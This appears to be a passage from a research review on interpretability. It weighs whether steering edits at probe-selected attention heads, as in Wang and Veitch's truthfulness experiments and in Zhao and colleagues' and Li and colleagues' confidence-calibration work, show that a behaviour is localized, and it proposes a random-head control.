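In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to select 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in Alpaca-7B, that seemed to represent truthfulness. Adding simple steering vectors worked far better at these heads than at random ones. But when they trained the edit for each set of heads to make truthful answers more likely than false ones, editing random heads often worked as well as editing the selected ones, and nearly as well as fine-tuning across all the heads. Five of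 24 randomly chosen heads were also as effective when edited alone, though none of the five had high probe accuracy.

This weakens Zhao and colleagues' argument that lower ECE is further evidence for their circuit. Their edits use averages and differences between averages, like the simple vectors in Wang and Veitch's first test. The components Zhao and colleagues found may be good places for such edits without being the only ones that control stated confidence. Their tests of individual components are better evidence because they measure what each component contributes when the answer changes.

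Li and colleagues reduced overconfidence without searching for individual components. They trained a coefficient for every head in four consecutive layers (128 heads in Qwen and 32 in Gemma), with a penalty that kept most coefficients near 1. Token position did matter, since edits at Qwen's first two confidence tokens failed. A researcher could test whether ranking individual components helps by training the same edit on the ten top-ranked components and on many random sets of ten from the same layers, all at the readout position.
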